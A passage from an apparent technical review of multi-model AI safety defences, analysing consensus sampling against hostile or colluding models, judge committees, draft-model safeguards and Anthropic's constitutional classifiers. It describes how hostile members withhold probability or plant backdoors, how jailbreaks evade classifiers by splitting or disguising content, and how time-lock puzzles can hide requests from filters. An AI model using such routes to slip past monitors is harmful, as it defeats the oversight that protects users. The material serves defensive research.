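where the overlap is that of the two safe members. An overlap of 0.2 gives a limit of 0.9ᴿ. To be sure of abstaining on no more than 5% of prompts, the operator would need 29 rounds, and the risk could be up to 29 times that of the safe members. For larger groups, the limit depends on the overlap of the k − s + 1 safe members that agree best, divided by s.

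Small differences between models can add up over a long answer. Suppose one model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at every token, and another gives them 0.5 each. Their overlap is 0.9 for one token, about 0.31 for 100 tokens and about 0.0014 for 1,000. If the third model is hostile and gives zero probability to the answers the other two share, the software needs about 1,000 rounds to produce a 1,000-token answer half the time.

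Real models may not differ at every token in this way. Kalai and colleagues argue that a good model adapts to the text before it. For example, two models may tend to use different punctuation, but once half an answer is written in one style, both will probably continue in that style, so they would differ once instead of hundreds of times.

Vyas and colleagues trained two models with 350 million parameters each on separate parts of the same collection of web text. Applied token by token, CP-Δ had an average divergence, as defined for near access-freeness, of 0.228 bits per token. If these divergences simply added up, 100 tokens would give 22.8 bits, a factor of about 7 million. This is a pessimistic estimate for whole answers, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. The larger models agreed more closely than a pair with 125 million parameters each, for which the average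 was 0.508 bits per token, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

A factor of about 7 million (22.8 bits) is acceptable for copyright. The models' uncertainty about the next token averaged about 3.2 bits, so a model without access to a particular passage of 100 tokens would write it with a probability of roughly 2⁻³²⁰. Multiplying this by 7 million raises it only to about 2⁻²⁹⁷. But a chatbot can't make 7 million attempts at each answer.

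An operator can measure the overlap of two models before combining them. The overlap is the average of min(1, p₂(y)/p₁(y)) over answers y drawn from the first model, where p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities the two models assign to y. Price and colleagues study total variation distance, which is 1 minus this overlap. With accurate probabilities, estimating it to within an error of ε takes a number of answers proportional to 1/ε², so an error of 0.05 takes on the order of 400. Without access to the probabilities, the best method they found needs far more queries.

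Following the advice to combine models from different developers also tends to reduce overlap, because such models are less likely to assign similar probabilities to a long answer. Two copies of one model overlap completely but share the same weaknesses.

Requiring agreement also means rejecting excellent answers that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the model that seems most brilliant might be the hostile one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards body NIST approved. By their account, it seemed the most elegant option at the time, but years later it turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor from the National Security Agency.

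### Raising the overlap

The simplest solution is to use consensus sampling only for short, restricted answers. In a yes-or-no decision, if one model gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.8, their overlap is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also suggest chemical formulas and factual identifications, where there may be only a few reasonable ways to write the answer. This restriction would exclude most of what people ask chatbots to write, including essays and computer programs.

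For longer answers, they propose steering all the members towards one standard set of probabilities, which could come from a small model too weak to hide messages or plant subtle flaws. Several large models would each write a short hint, and the small model would write an answer from each hint. Because the same small model writes every answer, the resulting probabilities should overlap more than those of the large models. The large models could then check whether the answer is correct. But the small model may not be able to follow hints about difficult problems, which are the ones operators would mainly want the large models' help with.

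Another proposal keeps the small model's probabilities but restricts them to valid answers. If the task is to prove a theorem, valid proofs would keep their relative probabilities and invalid ones would get zero. Members could in principle agree on these probabilities, but a small model might almost never produce a valid proof. Developers could instead train large models to stay close to the small one while producing valid answers. Kalai and colleagues have not tested any of these ideas, and describe raising the overlap as the next stage of the research.

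They also suggest giving one model several system prompts, each designed to prevent a different kind of harm. This is easy to try and should preserve much of the overlap, but the prompted versions would all share any backdoor in the model.

Finally, the operator can accept answers more readily. Kalai and colleagues multiply the release probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1. This raises the limit on risk by the same factor and allows L more bits to leak. In the worked case with L = 1, the software always releases a and b when it draws them, and releases u 6% of the time. With three rounds, abstention falls from 16% to 3%, while the risk rises from 0.018 to 0.028.

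Running the original algorithm for six rounds would also cut abstention to 3%, with a lower risk of 0.021. The modified algorithm is faster, though, especially when the overlap is small. At L = 10, the operator could replace about 1,000 rounds with one, provided that the release probabilities were low enough to be multiplied without reaching the maximum. Kalai and colleagues argue that the higher theoretical risk may be acceptable because an attacker who doesn't know the other members' probabilities would find it hard to exploit. In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui, Fu and colleagues object to the abstentions and propose a variant that always answers.

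## Consensus sampling that always answers

Abstaining protects the user from an unsafe answer but leaves them without any answer. In July 2026, Cui and colleagues published an alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, in the *Findings of ACL 2026*. They argue that people want a group of models to do mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis as well as avoid harm, and that abstention is unacceptable for such tasks.

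Cui and colleagues take their requirements from distributed computing, where a group of servers has to keep working even if some are faulty or hostile. Of the n models in a group, s are safe and the other f = n − s, a minority, are hostile. The hostile models may report any probabilities and coordinate with each other. The group's risk should be at most n times the safe models' mean risk, plus a negligible amount. The group must also have liveness, meaning that it remains able to deliver an answer, even a risky one. If half the models turn hostile, Cui and colleagues no longer promise a proof, but they still want to avoid a catastrophic failure.

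### How withholding probability helps a hostile member

The earlier example has three models and s = 2. Two ordinary models assign probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to the acceptable answers a and b and the unsafe answer u. If the third model is also ordinary, with probabilities of (0.55, 0.44, 0.01), the original algorithm releases an answer in 95% of rounds, and about 1.1% of the released answers are u.

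The hostile third model instead assigned zero probability to a and b. That cut the chance of releasing an answer to 45.5% per round and raised the chance of abstaining after three rounds from about one in 8,000 to 16%. It also doubled the share of answers that were u, but the chance of releasing u stayed at 1% per round.

Cui and colleagues show that withholding can make the software more likely to release an unsafe answer than a safe one, once it has drawn that answer. Suppose the hostile model gives the unsafe answer u a probability of 0.01, as the others do, and puts the rest on text that no other model would write. The software then releases u every time it draws u, but releases the safe answer a only 68% of the times it draws a. They conclude that collusion greatly weakens the original method. But this comparison leaves out how often the software draws each answer. It draws u only 1%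 of the time, so the original limit on risk still holds.

Withholding does more damage when there are more hostile members. If one of the two ordinary models also turned hostile, both hostile members could give a and b zero probability. The two smallest probabilities for each would then be zero, so the software would never release either.

### Choosing among the rejected answers

Reliable Consensus Sampling starts like the original, but it keeps the answers that it rejects. The software:

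1. runs up to R rounds of the original algorithm and stores each rejected answer with its release probability;
2. if all R rounds fail, keeps the s stored answers with the highest release probabilities, or all of them if R is smaller than s;
3. adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the members gave each remaining answer;
4. returns the answer with the largest sum.

The sum leaves out the s smallest probabilities, so a hostile member can't lower an answer's sum by giving that answer a probability of zero. In the example, n − s is 1, so the sum for a is 0.60, the higher of the two ordinary models' probabilities.

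But a hostile member can raise the sum for its own answer. If it always answers u, the sum for u is 1, which is more than the 0.60 for a and the 0.49 for b. The same problem arises in larger groups, because the sum includes as many probabilities as there are hostile members. If those members all give the same answer a probability of 1, no other answer can have a larger sum.

Only step 2, which removes answers with low release probabilities, can prevent the software from returning u. With three rounds, it discards one of the three stored answers. A single u would be discarded, but if two or three of the answers are u, the software returns u. This happens in 66% of the cases that reach the final choice, and it raises the overall risk from 0.018 with the original algorithm to 0.125. Step 2 removes nothing when R is no larger than s. With two rounds, for example, it keeps both answers and the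 risk is 0.27.

An operator could avoid abstention in this example by running the original algorithm with no limit on rounds. The algorithm would then need 2.2 rounds on average and have a risk of 0.022. Running it without a limit becomes too slow when the members rarely agree, which is also when the new method relies most on its final choice.

### The term that the proof calls negligible

Let μ be the mean risk of the s safe members, Z the probability that one round releases an answer, and ρ the probability that the final choice is unsafe. Cui and colleagues prove that

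risk ≤ R × μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ.

The first term is the original limit. The second is the amount added by always answering, which the paper calls negligible. In cryptography, a negligible quantity shrinks faster than one over any power of a security parameter, which here determines the number of rounds. The claim is correct if Z stays the same while R grows without limit. But the theorem also requires R to be no larger than the number of models, and Z may be tiny for long answers.

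The earlier example of two models that differ slightly at each of 1,000 tokens, with a hostile third model, has a Z of about 0.0007. After nine rounds, (1 − Z)ᴿ is 0.994, so the final choice would produce more than 99% of the answers. Reducing that share to 1% would take about 6,600 rounds, and the theorem would require at least that many models.

The proof shows only that Z is above zero, and its argument for that is also flawed. The argument relies on at least s − f members giving an answer a positive probability. With two safe members and one hostile member, s − f is 1. If only one of the three gives an answer a positive probability, the two smallest probabilities are both zero, so the answer adds nothing to Z.

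Real systems can reach this extreme. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) describes a method related to consensus sampling that works token by token and is intended to stop one model from passing hidden traits to another. In tests on a model called K2.6, with questions about favourite animals, the method abstained partway through the animal's name or just after it. At those points, the two reference models had no possible next token in common, because nucleus sampling had removed the less likely tokens.

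A better rule for the final choice would not solve the problem. Suppose three models have no answers in common, one is hostile, and the other two never produce an unsafe answer. A method that always answers must return one of their answers. The probabilities of choosing each model's answer add up to 1, so at least one model's answer is chosen with probability a third or more. If that model is the hostile one, the risk is at least a third, even though the mean risk of the two safe models is zero.

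The optimality proof by Kalai and colleagues includes a general version of this. Any method that never abstains returns some answer at least 1/Z times as often as the members of some group of size s would on average. If Z is 0.001, the worst-case factor is at least 1,000, whatever final rule the method uses.

### What the simulation measured

Cui and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of models. They built the safe members' probabilities from the outputs of three Qwen models on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. One of the three, Qwen3Guard, is designed to judge whether text is safe. They made the hostile members by altering the safe members' probabilities. Their reported results come from 8,000 repetitions.

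Their main measure, the safe rate, is the share of results that came from a safe member. This fits their aim of not defining unsafe content, but nobody checked whether the content was harmful. An answer with instructions for a weapon would count as safe if a safe member wrote it, and a harmless answer from a hostile member would count against the method.

Averaged over all settings, the safe rate was 12.56% for the original algorithm and 77.42% for the new one. The original abstained in 75.75% of runs, and the new one never did. The two algorithms took about the same time.

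The table adds a column for the share of runs that returned an answer from a hostile member, calculated by subtracting the published safe rate and abstention rate from 100%.

| Setting and method | Answer from a safe member | Answer from a hostile member | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile minority, original | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| Hostile minority, new method | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
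| Half hostile, original | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% |
| Half hostile, new method | 81.49% | 18.51% | 0% |
| Collusion, original | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Collusion, new method | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

The new method therefore returned about twice as many answers from hostile members as the original did, both with an ordinary hostile minority and when members colluded. It also returned many more answers from safe members.

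This arithmetic assumes that the safe rate is a share of all runs, including abstentions. Cui and colleagues define it as a proportion of "final responses", which is ambiguous. But they also write that abstention reduces it, which makes sense only if the denominator includes abstentions. If it left them out, the same figures would mean that the original method returned a hostile member's answer in about 22% of runs with a hostile minority, more than the new method.

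The original method looks much worse when only the answers it returned are counted. With a hostile minority, 28% of those answers came from hostile members, compared with 17% for the new method. Under collusion, the figures are 91% and 32%. Users therefore have more reason to trust an answer from the new method, although the original returns hostile answers to fewer prompts because it can abstain.

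The abstention rates also show that the extra term in the proof was large. The new method makes its final choice as often as the original abstains, which was in 72 to 83% of simulated runs. The limit on risk could still be low if the final choice were almost always safe. But assuming the earlier rounds went the same way for both methods, about 13% of final choices came from a hostile member when a minority was hostile, and about 20% did under collusion.

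These shares could be higher against members that attack the final choice directly. Cui and colleagues' analysis of collusion covers hostile members that withhold probability from safe answers, but not members that put all their probability on one unsafe answer, which is the best way to win the final choice.

### Excluding members after a bad answer

A version with feedback is meant to make the group safer over time. The software records which member gave each returned answer the highest probability. If somebody later judges the answer unsafe, the software leaves that member out for similar prompts. Cui and colleagues explain this by analogy with entangled quantum states, although the algorithm only compares ordinary probabilities. In their simulations, about 90% of the members it identified as unsafe really were.

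Feedback could help with harmful content that people can recognise, but not with a hidden message that nobody finds, which is the kind of harm consensus sampling was designed for. Mistakenly excluding a safe member also brings the hostile ones closer to a majority. Cui and colleagues add that members must be unable to deny or change the probabilities they reported earlier, and suggest a blockchain to enforce this.

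They also suggest a version for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities, in which each model scores how strongly it supports an answer. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't give every unsafe answer a high probability. It could give them all high scores, though, unless the operator limits the scores, and the original proof doesn't cover scores.

### What an abstention costs

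The strongest point in favour of Cui and colleagues is that few people would use a system that doesn't answer three quarters of their prompts. Abstention can also help an attacker, because a hostile member that can't get its own answers through may still make the group abstain so often that the operator switches the defence off.

Kalai and colleagues accept abstention as a drawback of requiring agreement, and Adam Kalai called it "not the worst failure mode" in his talk. An abstention is also visible, so the operator can try again or pass the prompt to a person, whereas a planted flaw in a program may go unnoticed.

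Abstention is useful in medical diagnosis, one of the tasks for which Cui and colleagues rule it out. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) argues that a medical system needs to abstain reliably so that a clinician can take the questions it can't answer. It cites a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that leading models almost never abstain when they should. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, also recommends that a model decline to answer when it is uncertain.

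Abstaining can also make the remaining answers much more accurate. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The panel was right 73.4% of the time when it answered every question. Answering only when all four models agreed raised its accuracy to 92.5%, but it then answered only 53.4% of the questions. Agreement helped less on GPQA, a difficult science test, where unanimous answers were wrong 23% of the time because the models made the same mistakes.

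An operator can weigh abstentions against wrong answers by assigning a penalty to each. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes the standard approach for classifiers. A correct answer has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and an abstention has a penalty of c. Under Chow's rule, the system should abstain when its most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − c of being right. If c is 0.1, it should answer only when that probability is above 90%.

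The same reasoning applies to the final choice in Reliable Consensus Sampling if an answer from a hostile member counts as the error. With a hostile minority, about 13% of the final choices in the simulation came from hostile members, so answering was better than abstaining only if an abstention was more than about 13% as bad as a hostile answer. Under collusion, the figure was 20%. In both cases, an operator who would accept ten abstentions to avoid one hostile answer should prefer the original method, while one who would accept only three should prefer Reliable Consensus Sampling.

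Cui and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the software flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or make the final choice. With a hostile minority, it would abstain in about 36% of runs and return a hostile member's answer in about 12.5%. It would return fewer answers from both safe and hostile members than the version that always answers. Cui and colleagues present it as giving up some safety for efficiency, because it returns fewer safe members' answers, but an operator worried about a planted flaw would consider it safer, because it returns fewer hostile members' answers.

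## Several models as judges of one answer

An operator can also have several models vote on whether a finished answer is harmful. This avoids the main difficulty of consensus sampling, because two models can agree on whether an essay is harmful even if they would never write the same one. But judges cannot find a card number hidden in a picture by looking at it, however many of them vote.

### Ways to combine verdicts

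The operator has to decide how many judges must object to block an answer. A veto rule requires only one, while a majority rule requires more than half.

Suppose three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. All three miss a harmful answer with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%, and at least one flags a harmless answer with probability 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%. The same kind of calculation gives the rest of the table.

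| Rule for blocking | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge objects | 10% | 2% |
| Any of three judges objects (veto) | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three object (majority) | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Most answers are harmless, so even a small rate of wrong objections can affect many users. If 1,000 in every million answers are harmful, the majority rule misses 28 of them and the veto rule misses one. The veto rule stops those 27 extra harmful answers but also blocks about 57,600 more harmless ones than the majority rule does. That may be worthwhile for answers that help with weapons but hardly for insults, and an operator can use a different rule for each category of harm.

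Counting votes ignores how confident each judge is. If the judges give probabilities of harm, the operator can add them up and block any answer whose total exceeds a threshold, say 1.5 for three judges. Scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.70 add up to 1.60, so the answer is blocked even though only one judge rates harm as more likely than not. Scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 add up to 1.15, so the answer passes, although a majority vote would have blocked it.

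An operator who knows the judges' error rates can also turn their votes into a probability. In the example, a judge is 0.90/0.02 = 45 times as likely to object to a harmful answer as to a harmless one, and 0.10/0.98 ≈ 0.102 times as likely to approve it. If b of the three judges object,

odds of harm after the vote = odds before the vote × 45ᵇ × 0.102³⁻ᵇ.

If 1% of answers are harmful, one objection lowers the probability of harm to 0.47%, because the two approvals outweigh the objection. Two objections raise the probability to 68%, and three raise it to 99.9%.

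### When judges miss the same answers

These figures depend on independent errors, but judges built on language models often make the same mistakes. Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 cases that a judge should block, without an attacker who adapted to the judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the cases both missed the same 5.2%, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent. The second judge caught only about half of what the first missed.

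Pairing a judge with a filter made of fixed rules worked much better. The filter alone missed 13.4% of the cases, but the two together missed only 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid them, so this result may not hold under attack.

Yang converts joint misses into the number of independent judges that would produce them. For the two judges, this is log(0.052)/log(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added about as much as a third of an independent one. The data don't show why the two failed together. Differences in how hard the cases were explain between 32% and 62% of the correlation, depending on how it is calculated.

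Correlation also lowers the share of harmless answers that a veto rule blocks. If the three judges tend to object to the same ones, the rule blocks fewer than 5.9% of harmless answers, and only 2% if the judges are identical.

### Dividing the work among agents

*AutoDefense* (2024) describes a system that gives copies of a language model different tasks instead of equal votes. One agent analyses the intention behind an answer, another infers what the user probably asked, and a third uses both analyses to decide whether the answer is safe. A coordinator controls which agent responds next. The agents receive only the answer, so the wording of a jailbreak prompt can't influence them directly.

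The system was designed for small models, which often fail to follow long instructions but may manage a narrower task. With Llama 2 13B as all three agents, it reduced attack success on GPT-3.5 from 55.74% to 7.95%. With the safety classifier Llama Guard added, the system blocked fewer harmless answers.

Only the last agent decides, so this is not a vote, and a mistake in one of the analyses can mislead that agent. Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested whether the extra agents help. They collected 390 GPT-3.5 answers to each of three jailbreak templates, used GPT-3.5 for the agents too, and took GPT-4.1's labels as correct. The percentages below follow from their counts.

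| Jailbreak template | Agents | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one from *AutoDefense* | 1 | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| | 2 | 18.9% | 3.5% |
| | 3 | 21.6% | 1.0% |
| BetterDan | 1 | 4.3% | 73.0% |
| | 2 | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| | 3 | 26.7% | 1.1% |
| JB | 1 | 2.8% | 62.9% |
| | 2 | 38.1% | 22.9% |
| | 3 | 64.7% | 10.9% |

Adding agents made the system more lenient but not always more accurate. Going from one agent to three cut total errors from 205 to 34 on BetterDan, but raised them from 116 to 158 on JB and from 32 to 43 on the original template.

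More harmful answers got through with every added agent, although Wit and Pang conclude in their abstract that several agents improve resistance to jailbreaks, especially by reducing false negatives. They count harmless answers as positives, so their false negatives are harmless answers that the system blocked, and their false positives are harmful answers that it let through. In the body of the paper, they recognise that false positives are the more serious error.

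The single agent may be better than its total errors suggest, because every harmless answer in the test came from a failed jailbreak. Many of those answers were probably refusals, and blocking a refusal does the user little harm. But the test included no ordinary requests, and a judge that blocked 73% of the answers to them would be useless.

Wit and Pang suggest that splitting the task leaves each agent without an overview of the whole answer. Many of the errors on JB involved answers that combined a refusal with harmful content. Agents running on the same model can also miss the same harmful content. The single agent missed six harmful JB answers, and the setups with two and three agents also missed five of those. Some of the labels are doubtful too. GPT-4.1 classed one answer as harmful although the answer only listed programming languages common in malware.

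AutoDefense still helps on newer models. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) compared it with their own method on four attacks, using GPT-4o-mini to score the answers. AutoDefense reduced the average attack success rate from 32.3% to 13.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.9% to 15.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 17.4% to 5.2% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

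On Gemini, however, a simpler defence did almost as well. It has the model review its earlier answers and add safety advice to later prompts. This reduced the average success rate to 5.9%, but on the two smaller models the rate stayed at about 25%. The division of labour may therefore matter less as models get better at judging answers without it. Hu and Hooi report that their method, which learns rules from past failures, did better than either, but they were comparing it with a rival's work. Their method needs about three times as many model calls as an undefended model and takes 1.43 times as long, which they describe as comparable to AutoDefense.

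### Accuracy and cost

Xu and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human labels for their survey, and found that a multi-agent judge was the most accurate. Its F1 score was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for Llama Guard. The F1 score combines missed harmful answers and wrong objections in one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + wrong objections + misses).

A judge that catches 90 of 100 harmful answers and wrongly flags ten harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.90. One that catches 99 and wrongly flags one scores 0.99. The attack success rate according to the multi-agent judge was also within 0.34 percentage points of the rate according to people, while Llama Guard's rate was off by 8.33 points.

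Both judges scored 0.80 on another measure, Fleiss's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. This was close to the human level of 0.84. Llama Guard was also 47 times as fast and used an eighteenth of the tokens. Judges that were a single prompted language model often relied on superficial cues, such as an answer beginning with "sure", or misjudged harmful content in a fictional setting.

These results apply to judges in an experiment, where the tester can show them the original harmful request. An operator checking live answers has only the user's prompt. The results therefore support using several agents to score a defence when accuracy matters more than speed, but are weaker evidence for using them to check every answer to a customer.

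For live checks, an operator could run Llama Guard many times, or a few inexpensive judges from different model families, for the cost of one multi-agent verdict. Using different judges is more promising, provided that they miss different harmful answers, because repeated runs of the same judge would mostly repeat its mistakes.

### A committee of weak judges

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, tested all 20 possible committees of three judges drawn from six weak or medium-sized models. Each committee judged answers from five target models, with the user's request as context, and flagged an answer if at least two judges classified it as harmful. A stronger model supplied the reference labels but would not be used in deployment.

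The committee's lift is the share of flagged answers that are harmful divided by the share of all answers that are harmful. The highest lift in the experiment was about 16, which is the lift if, for example, 80% of flagged answers and 5% of all answers are harmful. Since the share of flagged answers that are harmful can't exceed 100%, a lift of 16 requires that at most 6.25% of all answers be harmful.

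A committee can have a high lift and still miss many harmful answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a committee flags ten, eight of them harmful. Its lift is 16, but it misses the other 42 harmful answers. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure leakage, the share of unflagged answers that are harmful. In this example, leakage is 42/990, or 4.2%, only slightly below the 5% rate among all answers.

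Committees of different models were more precise than committees of similar ones on several groups of target models, but not on all of them. They also gave operators more ways to balance missed harmful answers against wrong objections. A separate set of labels matched 99% of the reference labels, with a kappa of 0.795. These figures imply that about 95% of the labels would have matched by chance, because harmful answers were rare.

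The more judges voted against an answer, the more likely it was to be harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the committee for triage, not as a complete safeguard. An operator could release answers with no objections, block those with three, and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person. With the three independent judges from the start of this section and 1% of answers harmful, the stronger judge would read about 6% of all answers, and only 0.1% of the harmful ones would be released without further checks. That 0.1% would rise if the judges tended to miss the same harmful answers.

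### Letting small models answer first

A judge that reads only the prompt can reject an attack before the main model runs, but the prompt alone often doesn't show what the answer will contain. Llama Guard 2 detected only 71.6% of the prompts that AutoDAN had made for Llama 3 70B. Judging the finished answer is more reliable, but the main model has to generate that answer first, which takes compute.

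Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose having much smaller models answer the prompt first. A judge reads the prompt and these draft answers, and the large model receives the prompt only if the judge approves. The drafts can be poor because the user never receives them and they only need to show whether the prompt leads to harmful content.

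The method uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models, which weakens groups of models that vote. If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on a small one, the method can detect it from the small model's harmful drafts. To measure how often this happens, Cai and colleagues made 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large models and collected over four million answers from six small models of 125 million to one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe drafts had a different distribution for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts.

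Sampling several drafts raises the chance that at least one is harmful. If a jailbreak produces a harmful draft 30% of the time, at least one of ten independent drafts is harmful with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%. But if a harmless prompt produces a harmful draft 1% of the time, that probability is still about 10%, so a judge that rejected every prompt with even one harmful draft would block too many ordinary users.

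For two kinds of attack, GCG and AutoDAN, the method reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the large model's answer. The standard deviations (32.9% and 44.7%) were larger than the averages, so the results depended heavily on the combination of models and attacks, and an operator can't count on the average improvement.

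The time saving was clearer. With Llama 3 70B, the time from prompt to response was 97% shorter than when the judge read the large model's answer, presumably because rejected prompts never reached that model. Harmless prompts took only 0.59% longer, and the judge classified 98% of them correctly, the same share as without the drafts.

This defence can miss attacks that work only on the large model. For example, a small model may not understand an encoded request, so its drafts would be harmless nonsense even if the large model could read and answer the request. An operator could reduce this risk by also judging the large model's answer, but would then lose some of the savings.

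### A cheap check before an expensive one

Anthropic uses a combination of judges to protect its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through. The input classifier was meant to block attempts to get round the output classifier.

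Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and block. Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making a banned chemical weapon. When a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that constitutional classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest with rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

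Later tests showed that attackers could split up or disguise harmful content so that neither classifier recognised it. Such disguises often made the model less capable. Some disguises lowered its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The drop varied between disguises, and Anthropic warns that attackers may find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

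*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which replaces the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the user's input. This more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers, but required 50% more compute. To reduce the compute needed, the developers added a less compute-intensive classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more intensive one.

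In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies Claude's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to score harm. This takes almost no extra compute because Claude computes the activations anyway. If the score is high, a second stage combines a probe with the separate classifier to make the final decision.

The system blocks an exchange only if both stages object, as in a unanimous vote. Suppose the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the second objects to 95% of the flagged harmful exchanges and 1% of the flagged harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the system blocks about 90% of harmful exchanges and 0.05% of harmless ones. The second stage can't correct a miss by the first, so the operator should set the first to flag generously. A false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal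 unless the second stage agrees.

Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the original classifiers. In 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The one success in 198,000 attempts can't be read as each attacker's chance of success, because many attempts may have been variations on a method that had already failed, while a method that worked could succeed repeatedly. The low refusal rate is for a system aimed at a few kinds of weapon, so it can't be compared directly with rates for general safety filters. The results date from January 2026, a month before AISI announced its automated technique for generating universal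 jailbreaks.

Anthropic also found that the probe and the separate classifier caught different attacks, which makes combining them worthwhile. Tests by Xu and colleagues support reading activations. On two small models, Hidden State Guard, a defence that does this, stopped 96 to 97% of PAIR attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while Llama Guard stopped 0% on one model and 25% on the other. But against ActorBreaker, an attack spread over several messages, Hidden State Guard stopped only 32 to 46%.

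Other developers also use a first stage that takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of a fast classifier that only checks whether content is related to biology. This is an easier task than recognising harm, so the classifier may be harder to mislead, but it sends many harmless biology questions to the next stage.

### Why some filters must fail

Judges are cheaper to run when they do much less computation than the model they check, but this gap can make reliable filtering impossible. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, there are models for which no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

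Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover after a set amount of computation, but not sooner. Suppose a prompt contains a puzzle that takes 30 seconds to solve, and the filter has one second to check the prompt while the model has a minute to respond. The model can recover the hidden request and answer it. The filter can't distinguish a hidden request for a weapon from one for a cake recipe, so it has to block both or allow both.

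Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. Ten judges that run in parallel for one second each, followed by a vote, still form a filter that takes about one second. Dividing the work among them can't solve the puzzle faster. The result therefore applies to vetoes, majorities and sums of scores, whatever errors the individual judges make.

The guarantee that a puzzle can't be solved early rests on an unproven assumption that a particular mathematical problem is hard. One candidate is learning with errors, which involves solving a large system of linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Ball and colleagues point out that quantum computers could break other kinds of time-lock puzzle, while puzzles based on this problem may resist them.

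The result shows only that some such models exist. A chatbot would have to solve the puzzle correctly and then follow the request inside. A model that refused the request after recovering it would not need the filter. The drop in accuracy from 74% to 32% in Anthropic's tests suggests that even much simpler disguises can make current models perform much worse. The protection this gives may shrink as models become more capable.

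A filter can also block every prompt that it can't interpret. This would stop the puzzles but also block some harmless encrypted or encoded text, which few users of an ordinary chatbot need to send. The argument about prompts also doesn't rule out catching the answer. If the model replies in plain language, a judge can read the instructions for a weapon however well the request was hidden. An attacker would have to get the model to disguise its answer too. Output filters also have computational limits.

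The puzzle example depends on the filter having less computing time than the model. An operator can avoid the problem by giving the judge as much time as the model, which removes most of the savings, or by using the model's own computation. A probe like Anthropic's could read the activations after the model has solved the puzzle, when they may reveal what the request was. The theorem does not guarantee that the probe would recognise the request, but the probe would have information that a separate one-second judge could not obtain.

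## Stacking different defences against an attacker who adapts

Smoothing, mixing and judging act at different points between the prompt and the answer, so an operator can combine several. An attack then has to get past every one. This helps more when the defences fail on different attacks and when the attacker has not prepared for them.

### Three claims about a defence

The easiest claim to support is that a defence stops a fixed set of known attacks. A tester runs existing jailbreaks against the defended model and counts how many succeed. This measures how well the defence works against people who reuse known methods.

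In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and searches for prompts that get past it. Showing that a defence stops adaptive attacks is harder than showing that it stops attacks that weren't tuned against it, but a low attack success rate is then better evidence of safety. That evidence still covers only the searches that testers tried with the budget they had.

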